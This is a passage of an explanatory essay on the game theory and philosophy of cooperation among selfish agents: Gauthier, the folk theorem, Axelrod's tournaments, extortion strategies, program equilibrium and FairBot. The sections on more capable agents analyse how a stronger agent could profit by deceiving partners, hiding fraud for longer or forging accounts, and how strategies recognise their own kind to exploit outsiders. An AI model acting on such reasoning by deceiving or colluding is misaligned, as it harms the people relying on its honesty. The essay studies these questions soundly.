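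| Share of constrained maximisers | Ratio needed if *u″* = 2/3 and *u′* = 1/3 | Ratio needed with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

A few constrained maximisers among many cheats would need to be extremely good judges of character, so the argument is better at explaining why constraint might last than how it could begin. Even if almost everyone were a constrained maximiser, *p* would have to be about twice *q* for constraint to be advantageous with either set of payoffs. If people could only guess at each other's dispositions, *p* would be no higher than *q*, and constraint would never be advantageous.

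### The bargain and its starting point

A constrained maximiser cooperates only on reasonably fair terms, so Gauthier has to define fairness without assuming any morality. He treats it as the result of a bargain between rational people. Each compares what she would get from a proposal with the most she could have claimed, and works out what fraction of her possible gain she would give up. His principle, *minimax relative concession*, selects the agreement that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible.

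Suppose Ruth and Hal can share a cart and divide its time between them. Ruth would gain 100 units a year if she always had it, and Hal would gain 40. If each has it half the time, they gain 50 and 20, and each gives up half of the possible gain. If they divided the time so that their gains were equal, each would gain about 29, and Ruth would give up 71% of her possible gain. Gauthier's principle therefore favours sharing the time equally.

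The result also depends on what each party has if they don't agree. Gauthier limits this starting position with a *proviso*, adapted from John Locke, that forbids anyone to improve it by making others worse off. If Hal has spent the winter taking flour from Ruth's store, he can't treat the thefts as his starting point and ask her to pay him to stop. Ruth might accept such a deal under pressure, but she would have good reason to break it once the pressure ended.

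The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this puts contractarians in a difficult position. If they leave the starting point unrestricted, the bargain may reward whoever can make the worst threats. If they restrict it by appealing to fairness, they seem to assume some of the morality they meant to derive. Gauthier answers that rational people would refuse to deal on coercive terms. But a strong Hal could just as firmly refuse any deal that ignored his strength, and self-interest alone does not determine which of them should give way.

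### Whether the acts are rational too

Suppose constraint is the best disposition to have, and Hal has sent a full sack because he correctly judged that Ruth was constrained. Nothing she does now will change his decision. She gets 3 if she sends a full sack in return and 5 if she cheats. Gauthier says it is rational for her to send the full sack, because it was rational to have the disposition that leads her to do so.

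Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, so an act isn't always rational just because it was rational to acquire the disposition behind it. In one of his examples, a robber threatens a man's children to get him to open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him too irrational for threats to work. He was right to take it, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. A clearer case would be one in which a rich eccentric pays Ruth £1,000 to let a hypnotist give her an urge to throw away a sack of flour whenever it thunders. The money made the urge worth having, but it's already hers, so it's hard to believe that she acts rationally when she throws the flour away.

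A defender of Gauthier can reply that the eccentric paid regardless of what Ruth did later, whereas Hal cooperated because he predicted that she would send a full sack. Sending the sack is therefore more closely connected to the benefit than throwing flour away is. The two cases do differ in this way, but Ruth could still take 5 now. Whether she can reconsider matters more for predicting what she will do than the label "rational" does. If she can drop the disposition as soon as Hal's sack arrives, and he knows this, he won't send it. Gauthier's theory gives selfish agents a reason to bind themselves in advance, but it can help only those who are able to do so.

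According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier stopped describing the parties as bargaining maximisers in a 2013 article and instead called them "Pareto-optimizers", who look for an outcome that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off. They have no extra sympathy for each other, but they have a different standard of rational action, by which leaving the benefits of cooperation unclaimed is a mistake.

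This standard rules out mutual defection, since both traders could have had 3 instead of 1. It doesn't alone rule out cheating, because if Ruth has 5 and Hal has 0, any change that helps Hal leaves Ruth worse off. Gauthier therefore adds a rule for choosing among the remaining outcomes. For each party, the rule divides the actual gain from cooperation by the largest gain that party could have had, then selects the outcome in which the smallest of these fractions is as large as possible. For the shared cart, it still selects half the time each. The rule gives the same result as minimax relative concession whenever both rules start from the same baseline, because the fraction someone gains and the fraction she concedes add up to 1.

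The revision avoids the awkward step from disposition to act, but it has a drawback. The original theory was supposed to persuade someone who accepted only that she should serve her own interests. A straightforward maximiser can ask why she should adopt the new standard. If the answer is that people who adopt it do better, the old difficulty returns once her partner has cooperated.

### A bargain nobody made

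Gauthier's bargain never took place, and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to theories of this type that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all. Perhaps Ruth would have agreed last spring to lend Hal her mill in return for his cart, but he never asked, so she doesn't owe him the mill now. Gauthier defends the imaginary bargain as a way of finding out what practical rationality requires. But different imaginary bargains have different results. People who didn't know whether they would be rich or poor would agree to different rules from people who did, so Gauthier needs to explain why a selfish agent should follow the rules of his bargain in particular.

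In 2013 he replied that since people can't all sit down and negotiate, following the terms they would have reached brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may appeal to people who value such a society, but the argument was supposed to work for people who don't. A more modest version isn't open to this objection. If Ruth's potential partners do avoid people who reject fair terms, she has a selfish reason to accept those terms, based on how her partners will behave rather than on a hypothetical negotiation.

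Southwood's objection about guilt also applies to Gauthier, who seems to give the wrong kind of reason for acting well. If Ruth knowingly sells mouldy flour and a customer falls ill, the illness matters on his theory only because customers would never have agreed to such treatment. Most of us think the illness itself makes the sale wrong.

The motive skeptic would reply that Ruth's customers get good flour whatever her motive. But her motive can also affect what she does. A constrained maximiser benefits from being hard to read when she wants to cheat, so Ruth, unlike Hal, would have a reason to weaken her partners' ability to judge her, for instance by discouraging them from buying their own scales.

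Still, Gauthier can offer a reason to cooperate to an agent that doesn't care about anyone else, which other views often can't. Someone who thinks all reasons come from what an agent wants can't tell a completely selfish Ruth that the customer's illness gives her a reason to act differently, but Gauthier can at least tell her that she may do better by becoming trustworthy. Much everyday decency also seems to depend on reciprocity and reputation. People who are ready to keep fair agreements can avoid many damaging fights, even if nobody has worked out exactly which hypothetical bargain they are following.

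### What changes with a more capable agent

Greater capability weakens some of these arguments for honesty more than others. Hobbes told the Foole that he couldn't foresee other people's mistakes, but an agent that predicts people well can foresee some of them. Hume expected knaves to give in to temptation too often, which is less likely if the knave judges risks accurately and controls himself easily. Clever devils would find more loopholes in a constitution, but they might also design a better one.

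The effect on Gauthier's argument is harder to see, because a capable agent may be better at both detecting insincerity and feigning sincerity. His formula uses the same *q* for the chance that Ruth would fool a constrained partner and the chance that a straightforward partner would fool her, but these need not be equal. If we call the first chance *a* and the second *b*, then with *u″* at 2/3, *u′* at 1/3 and half the population constrained, the condition becomes *p* > 2*a* + *b*. When *a* and *b* are equal, *p* must be more than 3 times as large as either, as before. The figures below are invented.

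| Ruth's situation | *p* | *a* | *b* | 2*a* + *b* | Better disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is like everyone else | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Constrained |
| She becomes better at detecting cheats | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Constrained |
| She becomes better at deceiving | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Straightforward |
| She becomes better at both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | Straightforward |
| Everyone becomes better at detecting cheats | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Constrained |

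Deception counts for twice as much as detection here because, compared with not cooperating, Ruth gains 2/3 by exploiting an honest partner and loses only 1/3 by falling for a cheat. If she can fool honest partners at least half the time, constraint can't be the better disposition for her, even if nobody fools her. So an agent can have less reason to be trustworthy as it becomes more capable, but everyone has more reason to be trustworthy if agents in general get better at detection.

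Ruth's partners may adapt, however. If they learn that she is an exceptional liar, they will stop believing her assurances even when she means them, which lowers *p* as well as *a*. She might then gain by making herself easier to read, for example by opening her accounts and letting customers watch her fill the sacks. But her partners would need to tell whether the accounts were genuine, and a sufficiently capable Ruth might be able to forge them.

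## Repeated dealings in game theory

Gauthier's constrained maximisers can cooperate only if they judge each other's characters well. Partners who meet every week can cooperate without that skill, because each can see what the other did last time and respond to it. Ruth and Hal, for example, might exchange sealed sacks every week for the usual payoffs, with Hal now as selfish as Ruth. Each opens the other's sack at home, so either can cheat only once before the other finds out and can respond.

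The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's, taking into account the chance that there is a next round. If Ruth values next week's payoff at 95% of this week's, and there is a 90% chance that the market will still be open, her δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

### When honesty pays

Suppose both traders follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then always defect", which game theorists call *grim trigger*. If Ruth stays honest, she gets 3 every week, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). If she cheats now, she gets 5 this week and 1 in every later week, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good if

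3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Waiting to cheat later doesn't help, because Ruth faces the same comparison every week. Hal's threat is credible, because once Ruth is padding her sacks, he does best by padding his. He can't make a harsher threat, because Ruth can always get 1 a week by cheating. No other rule could therefore keep both traders honest every week with a δ below 1/2.

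This condition is easy to meet. If the traders were perfectly patient, so that δ was only the chance of meeting again, a δ of 1/2 would mean they met just twice on average.

But the calculation assumes that Ruth knows Hal is following grim trigger. If he plans to pad every sack, her best response is to pad hers too, so permanent cheating is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is. Suppose Ruth thinks Hal follows grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always cheats. If she follows grim trigger, she gets 3 a week if he does too, and 0 in the first week and 1 a week after that if he always cheats. She should start honestly, rather than always cheat, if *p* ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

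| Discount factor | Chance of reciprocation that Ruth needs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 3% |

When δ is at its theoretical minimum of 1/2, any doubt that Hal will cooperate makes her cheat. If she thinks he is equally likely to cooperate or cheat, she needs a δ of at least 0.6 to cooperate. This comparison is a test of *risk dominance*. One strategy risk-dominates another if it does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo) uses this test to argue that cooperation is often implausible even where it is an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives a stricter critical discount factor from a set of axioms and finds that it predicted well how people played in an experiment.

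The stricter threshold, unlike the ordinary one, depends on what the victim of a fraud gets. The formula for it in Breitmoser (2013), *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, gives (5 + 1 − 0 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.6 for our payoffs. If Ruth lost 5 units when cheated, instead of getting nothing, the ordinary threshold would still be 0.5, but the stricter one would rise to 0.8. Reducing the harm a cheat can do may therefore make people more willing to start cooperating, even if it doesn't punish cheating.

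With a δ of 0.75, a selfish trader should start honestly if at least a fifth of her possible partners will start honestly too and stay honest unless she cheats. It makes no difference to her whether they do this out of conscience or calculation. A conscientious minority could therefore be enough to start cooperation among selfish traders.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists have generalised the result for grim trigger into the *folk theorem*, so called because it circulated among them before anyone published it. According to the theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them.

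The exact version needs three definitions. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can force on her when she responds as well as she can, which is 1 in our game. A combination of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can reach it by some mixture of the game's outcomes. A *perfect equilibrium* is an equilibrium in which the players would also have an interest in carrying out their threats if the occasion arose. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the following for two players. Suppose a feasible combination of payoffs gives each player *i* a payoff *vᵢ* above her minimax payoff. Then there is some value below 1 such that, for every δ between it and 1, the infinitely repeated game has a perfect equilibrium in which each player *i* gets *vᵢ* on average.

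In one proof of the folk theorem for two players, both respond to any deviation by holding each other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition to ensure that the group can reward players who carry out a punishment. Without that reward, those players might prefer to let the offender off.

Cooperation is only one of the outcomes that meet these conditions. If δ is 0.95 and players respond to any departure by cheating permanently, all four arrangements below are equilibria. The averages ignore discounting within each cycle.

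| Arrangement | Ruth's weekly average | Hal's weekly average |
|---|---|---|
| Both send full sacks | 3 | 3 |
| They take turns to cheat each other | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hal is always honest, and Ruth cheats him for three weeks in every five | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Both always cheat | 1 | 1 |

Hal puts up with Ruth's frauds in the third arrangement because he gets 1.2, which is more than the 1 he would get if he resisted. This requires him to be very patient. If δ were 0.9, he would gain by cheating in the last honest week before Ruth's next three frauds, and the arrangement would break down. Patience makes cooperation possible, but it can also make a trader easier to exploit.

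The theorem also holds regardless of how cooperation affects people outside the game. As Blonski and Spagnolo point out, economists commonly use models like this one to study collusion, and greater patience makes price-fixing between rival millers more stable too.

The folk theorem therefore supports only part of the case for structural convergence. It shows that selfish agents can sustain cooperation, but equally selfish and patient agents can also get stuck in mutual defection. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of language-model agents, notes that game theorists distinguish equilibrium support from equilibrium selection. To predict that capable agents would cooperate, we would also need a reason to expect them to choose a cooperative equilibrium, such as a shared custom or a chance to talk beforehand.

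### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod looked for strategies that do well against a variety of opponents. In 1979 he invited researchers to submit computer programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs. Each of the 14 entries played 200 moves against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated would have scored 600 points each per game, compared with 200 each for two that always defected.

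The winner was *tit for tat*, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match. The eight "nice" programs, which were never the first to defect, took the top eight places and each averaged at least 472. The best of the other programs averaged 401. Tit for tat never outscored a partner, because it never defects more often than its partner does, but it won the tournament by getting its partners to cooperate.

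Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs. This time the entrants didn't know how long the matches would be, and tit for tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving Fortran code to work on modern machines and ran the tournament 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it won 31%. The programs cooperated on 75% of moves.

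Since the programs had no concern for each other, their cooperation can't have depended on moral motivation. It is less clear how far we can generalise from tit for tat's success. Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants in the second tournament knew that tit for tat had won the first and wrote programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. When they ran the original entries against 209 later strategies, the best of the originals came only 16th.

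The results also depended on the tournament's rules. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) took the scores from the first tournament, divided the programs into three groups of five in every possible way, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for tat won only 11% of these contests, but nice programs won 99.7%, so the results are much better evidence for being nice than for tit for tat in particular. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of setting.

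### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that use repetition to exploit a partner. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, they proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. An *extortion strategy* sets this relationship so that the player's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the partner's.

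With our payoffs, Ruth can make her gain three times Hal's by choosing at random with the following probabilities.

| What happened last week | Chance that Ruth sends a full sack |
|---|---|
| Both were honest | 11/13 |
| Ruth was honest and Hal cheated | 1/2 |
| Ruth cheated and Hal was honest | 7/26 |
| Both cheated | 0 |

If Hal is always honest, Ruth is honest in 7 weeks out of 11 on average. She gets about 3.73 a week and he gets about 1.91, so their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91. If Hal always cheats instead, both end up with 1. If Hal cares only about his own payoff and learns by trial and error which conduct gives him more, he will therefore learn to be honest with a partner who keeps cheating him.

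Extortion does much worse in a population where successful strategies spread, because extortioners start to meet each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) observes that two extortioners hold each other's gains to zero. In the example above, each would get 1 a week in the long run. They would also get 1 against tit for tat, while two tit-for-tat players would each get 3. A few extortioners therefore couldn't spread in a population of tit-for-tat players.

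*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) identifies a related class of generous strategies, which forgive partners who defect. In all but the smallest populations, these strategies could resist replacement by others and could replace the uncooperative members of their wider class.

This reply to Press and Dyson depends on extortioners having to play against each other. Their prospects improve if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes inside it. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) also finds that coercive strategies can be stable if the players using them recognise each other, since they can then exploit outsiders without exploiting one another.

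### Known endings, mistakes and crowds

If Ruth and Hal know that the market will close after ten weeks, the argument for honesty fails. In week 10 they have no future business to lose, so both cheat. In week 9 they know that they will both cheat in week 10 whatever happens, so honesty brings no reward and they cheat then too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier week. Cheating every week is therefore the only equilibrium outcome, however patient the traders are.

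The games in Axelrod's first tournament had a known length, yet most of the leading programs cooperated with each other throughout. In its match with tit for tat, the runner-up scored 600 to 595, the result it would get by cooperating for 198 moves and then defecting twice. If both programs had followed backward induction, they would have defected from the start and scored 200 each.

A little doubt about the partner can stop the unravelling. Suppose Hal plays tit for tat with probability *q* and otherwise always cheats. Ruth can cheat throughout, or she can be honest for as long as he is and cheat only in the last week. If the market lasts *n* weeks, the second plan is at least as good when *q* ≥ 1/(2*n* − 1). The threshold is 1/3 for two weeks, but only 1/19, or about 5%, for ten. A selfish trader may therefore behave well for most of a long relationship because her partner might have a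 conscience. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation isn't guaranteed here either. Changing the kind of unusual partner that players think they might have, however unlikely, can support any outcome in the folk theorem.

Mistakes can also undermine cooperation. If two traders who follow grim trigger each spoil 1% of their sacks by accident, there is about a 63% chance that an accident will end their cooperation for good within 50 weeks. Traders who follow tit for tat can recover, but one mistake starts alternating retaliation, and in the long run they average only 2.25 a week. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves in Axelrod's second tournament, cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. A more forgiving trader would lose less to accidents, but she would also give her partner more chances to cheat and claim it was an accident.

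In a large group these accidents add up. Suppose 100 traders each send one sack a week and accidentally spoil 1% of their sacks. If they agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone sends a bad sack, the agreement has only a 37% chance of lasting through the first week. Punishing only the offender would be better, but then the others need to know who it was. Suppose Ruth deals with 100 traders in rotation, one a week. If a victim tells everyone, she needs a δ of at least 1/2 to stay honest. If he tells nobody, she won't meet him again for 100 weeks, so she needs δ¹⁰⁰ ≥ 1/2, or a δ of at least about 0.993.

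### Cheating that stays hidden

Traders can have poor information about each other in several ways. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes perfect monitoring, in which everyone sees what everyone did, from public monitoring, in which everyone sees the same imperfect signal, and private monitoring, in which each sees a different one. Ruth and Hal would have public monitoring if they sold bread they made together and saw only how many customers complained.

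Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that patient players can still sustain the full range of outcomes with public signals if the signals meet certain conditions. The main one is that cheating by different players must produce different patterns of signals. If complaints rise equally whether Ruth supplies bad flour or Hal supplies too little salt, the traders can't tell whom to punish. But if bad flour makes the loaves heavy and too little salt makes them bland, the traders can work out who cheated over time.

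Private monitoring is harder, because a trader who has noticed a fraud may not know whether anyone else has. Theorists have extended the folk theorem to some of these cases. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) surveys extensions to networks in which players observe only their neighbours.

Delay matters even when every fraud eventually comes to light. Suppose Hal discovers Ruth's cheating only after *k* weeks. She gets 5 a week until then and 1 a week afterwards, so honesty is at least as good if

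3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/2, which means that when Ruth considers cheating, she must give the week in which she would be caught at least half the weight she gives the present week.

| Weeks before discovery | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.97 |
| 52 | 0.99 |

Dealing more often doesn't solve this by itself. If the traders meet daily and still take five weeks to notice a fraud, δ is higher for each exchange, but Ruth can also cheat many more times before anyone finds out.

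### Whether greater capability helps

Capable agents may be better at planning for the distant future, remembering past conduct and checking what they receive, all of which support cooperation. But they may also be better at hiding fraud. Consider a clumsy trader with a weekly discount factor (δ) of 0.9 whose cheating would be discovered after three weeks. She gives that week a weight of 0.9³, or 0.73, so she stays honest. A more capable trader with a δ of 0.98 who can hide her cheating for 50 weeks gives the week of discovery a weight of only 0.36. She cheats, although she cares more about the future, and her partners would have to catch her within 34 weeks to deter her.

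Memory has mixed effects too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* sums up the folk theorem with the phrase "Memory creates equilibria", and some of those equilibria involve grudges or extortion. Language-model agents in *The Memory Curse* (2026) cooperated less when they could recall more of the past.

Planning ahead may help agents keep to a cooperative arrangement once they have one. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), language-model agents that inferred their partner's strategy and compared long-term plans almost always followed a cooperative path in five repeated games, while agents that reasoned only about the current round did not. But the prompts specified the path, so the result does not show that planning ahead leads agents to choose cooperation.

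Foreseeing the end of a relationship can undermine cooperation. If only Ruth can tell that the market will close in ten weeks, she does best against a grim-trigger partner by cooperating until the last week and then cheating. If Hal can tell too, and each knows that the other knows, backward induction threatens cooperation in all ten weeks. Two capable agents might therefore cooperate for less time than two who did not know when their dealings would end, unless each thought the other might have a conscience.

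Computer tournaments suggest that skilled strategies cooperate more with some partners than with others. When Knight and colleagues put the original entries into a field of 272 strategies, programs trained by automated search took most of the top places. These programs cooperated strongly with each other but not with lower-ranking ones, and they seem to have succeeded partly by exploiting weak strategies. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) describes strategies trained to do well in populations where successful strategies replace others. Some evolved a "handshake", a pattern of opening moves by which they recognised their own kind, and these were the best at keeping newcomers out.

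## Agents that can read, predict or bind one another

Repeated dealings give selfish traders a reason to be honest only if they expect to meet again. Selfish agents can also cooperate in a single encounter if each one's actions depend on what it can verify or predict about the other's actions. Suppose Ruth and Hal, both selfish, will exchange sealed sacks once for the usual payoffs. This time each writes instructions for a packing machine, and each machine can read the other machine's instructions before it fills the sack.

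### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyses games in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Tennenholtz drew on von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file other programs can read. A player can therefore submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect."

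If Ruth and Hal both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If Ruth submits anything else, Hal's machine detects the mismatch and pads his sack, so she gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs alone, so the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*. The traders can cooperate this way without moral motivation or any prospect of future business. The usual argument for defecting assumes Hal's action stays fixed when Ruth changes hers, but here his action depends on the program she picks.

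Tennenholtz also proved a counterpart of the folk theorem, showing that programs can sustain much the same range of payoffs in a single exchange as repeated play can, including lopsided ones. For example, Ruth could propose a program under which Hal is always honest and she cheats him with probability 3/5. He would get 1.2 on average, but if he submitted anything else, her machine would defect and leave him with at most 1.

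The exact-copy program is also fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that it would defect against a copy with one extra comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. It would also defect against a translation of itself into another programming language. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to work out in advance who belonged on it.

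Ruth's machine could instead run Hal's program to find out what it does. But if Hal's program starts by running hers, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that has a small probability of cooperating without running the other program, and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. If the probability is 5%, two such programs simulate each other about 20 levels deep on average before one cooperates without simulating further, and every level above copies that move. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 only 5% of the time and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.2, less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

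Oesterheld likens his program to tit for tat. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that programs of this type treat any two opponents the same if they act the same way. They consider such programs more practical than those that rely on proofs.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can also reason about another program's code without running it. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, a defector cannot exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate.

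Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This is hard to foresee, since each program seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both will defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in a version of this case, and around 95% said that both programs would defect.

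By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C is true" can also prove C. Let C be "both FairBots cooperate". The system can prove the "if" statement by inspecting the code, since FairBots cooperate when they find a proof of C. It can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that amounts to "if there is a proof of S, then both FairBots cooperate".
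2. Suppose there is a proof of S. A machine can check it, so the system can also prove that it exists. Combining this fact with S gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
3. FairBots that find such a proof cooperate. So if there is a proof of S, both FairBots cooperate.
4. That is exactly what S states, so we have now proved S.
5. Since there is a proof of S, and S states that both FairBots cooperate if there is one, they cooperate. The system can follow the same steps, so the FairBots can find the proof.

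None of the steps assumes that the FairBots cooperate, so the argument isn't circular, although it looks that way. It works because finding the proof makes its conclusion true. The same reasoning wouldn't help prove an arbitrary conjecture, because the system usually can't prove that if the conjecture is provable, then it is true.

Barasz and colleagues worked with idealised agents that could search through proofs of any length. Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs that stop searching at a set length, as a real computer must. Two FairBots cooperate if their limit is high enough and defect if it is too low to complete the proof. Critch also showed that programs with different code will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. The search might take far too long, but Ruth could speed it up by giving Hal's machine the proof to check.

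*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem in the same way for agents whose policies depend on each other's policies. Cooperation doesn't have to be certain either. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. When *q* is 95%, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

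Löb's theorem can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues compared several rules for programs that search for proofs. The following results hold when the limit on proof length is high enough.

| Program's rule | Two copies together |
|---|---|
| Defect unless there is a proof that the other cooperates | Both cooperate |
| Cooperate unless there is a proof that the other defects | Both defect |
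| Cooperate only if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the other will" | Both cooperate |
| Defect only if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the other will defect" | Both defect |

The second rule sounds kinder than the first because a program that follows it gives the other program the benefit of the doubt, but two copies of such a program prove that they will defect and then do. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to companies. Two firms that cooperate mainly because neither knows enough to predict a betrayal might stop once they have inspected each other's records, so they should adopt the first kind of rule before they share those records.

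Barasz and colleagues object to FairBot because it cooperates even with programs that cooperate unconditionally. They prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. If Hal fills every sack out of conscience, FairBot cooperates with him and PrudentBot defects. Barasz and colleagues defend this by arguing that we owe an unconditional cooperator nothing, just as we owe nothing to a cold virus that happens not to make us sicker. They add that if we cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would no longer form a prisoner's dilemma. PrudentBot's proof-based cooperation therefore doesn't extend to agents that can't or won't retaliate.

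### Choosing alongside someone similar

Suppose neither trader can read what the other has written, but Ruth knows that Hal thinks much as she does. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. J. V. Howard, whom Barasz and colleagues quote, compares the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum. Ruth could therefore expect Hal to choose whatever she does, as an agent would if it met its own copy. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*.

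The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose Hal makes the same choice as Ruth with probability *q*, whichever choice she makes. If she cooperates, she expects 3*q*. If she defects, she expects 1 when he also defects and 5 when he doesn't, for a total of *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating has the higher conditional expected payoff when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, which means when *q* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

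| Chance that Hal makes the same choice | Ruth expects if she cooperates | Ruth expects if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5/7 (about 71%) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

Whether Ruth should act on these figures depends on what makes a decision good. Conitzer explains the two main views in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* compares how well off it would expect to be given that it had chosen each option, so it cooperates if *q* is above 5/7. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its choice would cause.

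The causal decision theorist objects that Hal has already packed his sack and nothing Ruth does now can change what's in it, so cheating still dominates, however similar the traders are. Ruth may learn something about Hal's sack from her own choice, just as she might expect rain when she sees people carrying umbrellas, but leaving her umbrella at home wouldn't prevent the rain.

Even an evidential decision theorist might cheat after taking account of everything she knows. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses this point, known as the tickle defence, to argue that many everyday cases involve less correlation than they seem to. Suppose Ruth and Hal share an upbringing that is equally likely to incline both to honesty or both to cheating, and each independently follows that inclination 90% of the time. They then make the same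 choice 82% of the time, which is above 5/7. But if Ruth can tell she is inclined to honesty, she already knows Hal's sack is 90% likely to be full. Her own choice adds no information about his, so she expects 2.7 from honesty and 4.6 from cheating.

An agent that follows *functional decision theory* makes the choice it would want its decision procedure to produce everywhere that procedure is used. If Hal is an exact copy of Ruth, the same procedure determines what each of them puts in the sack, so she cooperates. If they merely grew up in the same town, they may not share a procedure, in which case the theory doesn't give her this reason to cooperate.

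Critch defends FairBot with a related argument. No program can defect against FairBot and have it cooperate, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A causal decision theorist may think that when two FairBots in separate rooms print their choices at the same moment, one of them would do better by printing "defect", but FairBot would not cooperate with a program that did so.

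Conitzer also describes an offer that makes causal decision theorists lose money. A predictor that is right 75% of the time puts $3 in each of two boxes unless it predicts that the agent will buy that box. Each box costs $1, and the agent can buy one or neither. Since at most one box is empty, a causal decision theorist thinks at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3, so she buys it. But the box she buys holds money only a quarter of the time, so she loses 25 cents on average. Other bets can exploit agents that follow evidential decision theory, so this example doesn't settle which theory is right.

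Program equilibrium doesn't depend on which decision theory is right. DiGiovanni points out that a causal decision theorist can submit a conditional program too, because the other player's program reads it and responds. Her choice of program causally affects what the other player does, as signing a contract would. Superrationality is more controversial because neither agent's choice causally affects the other's.

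### Partners who never meet

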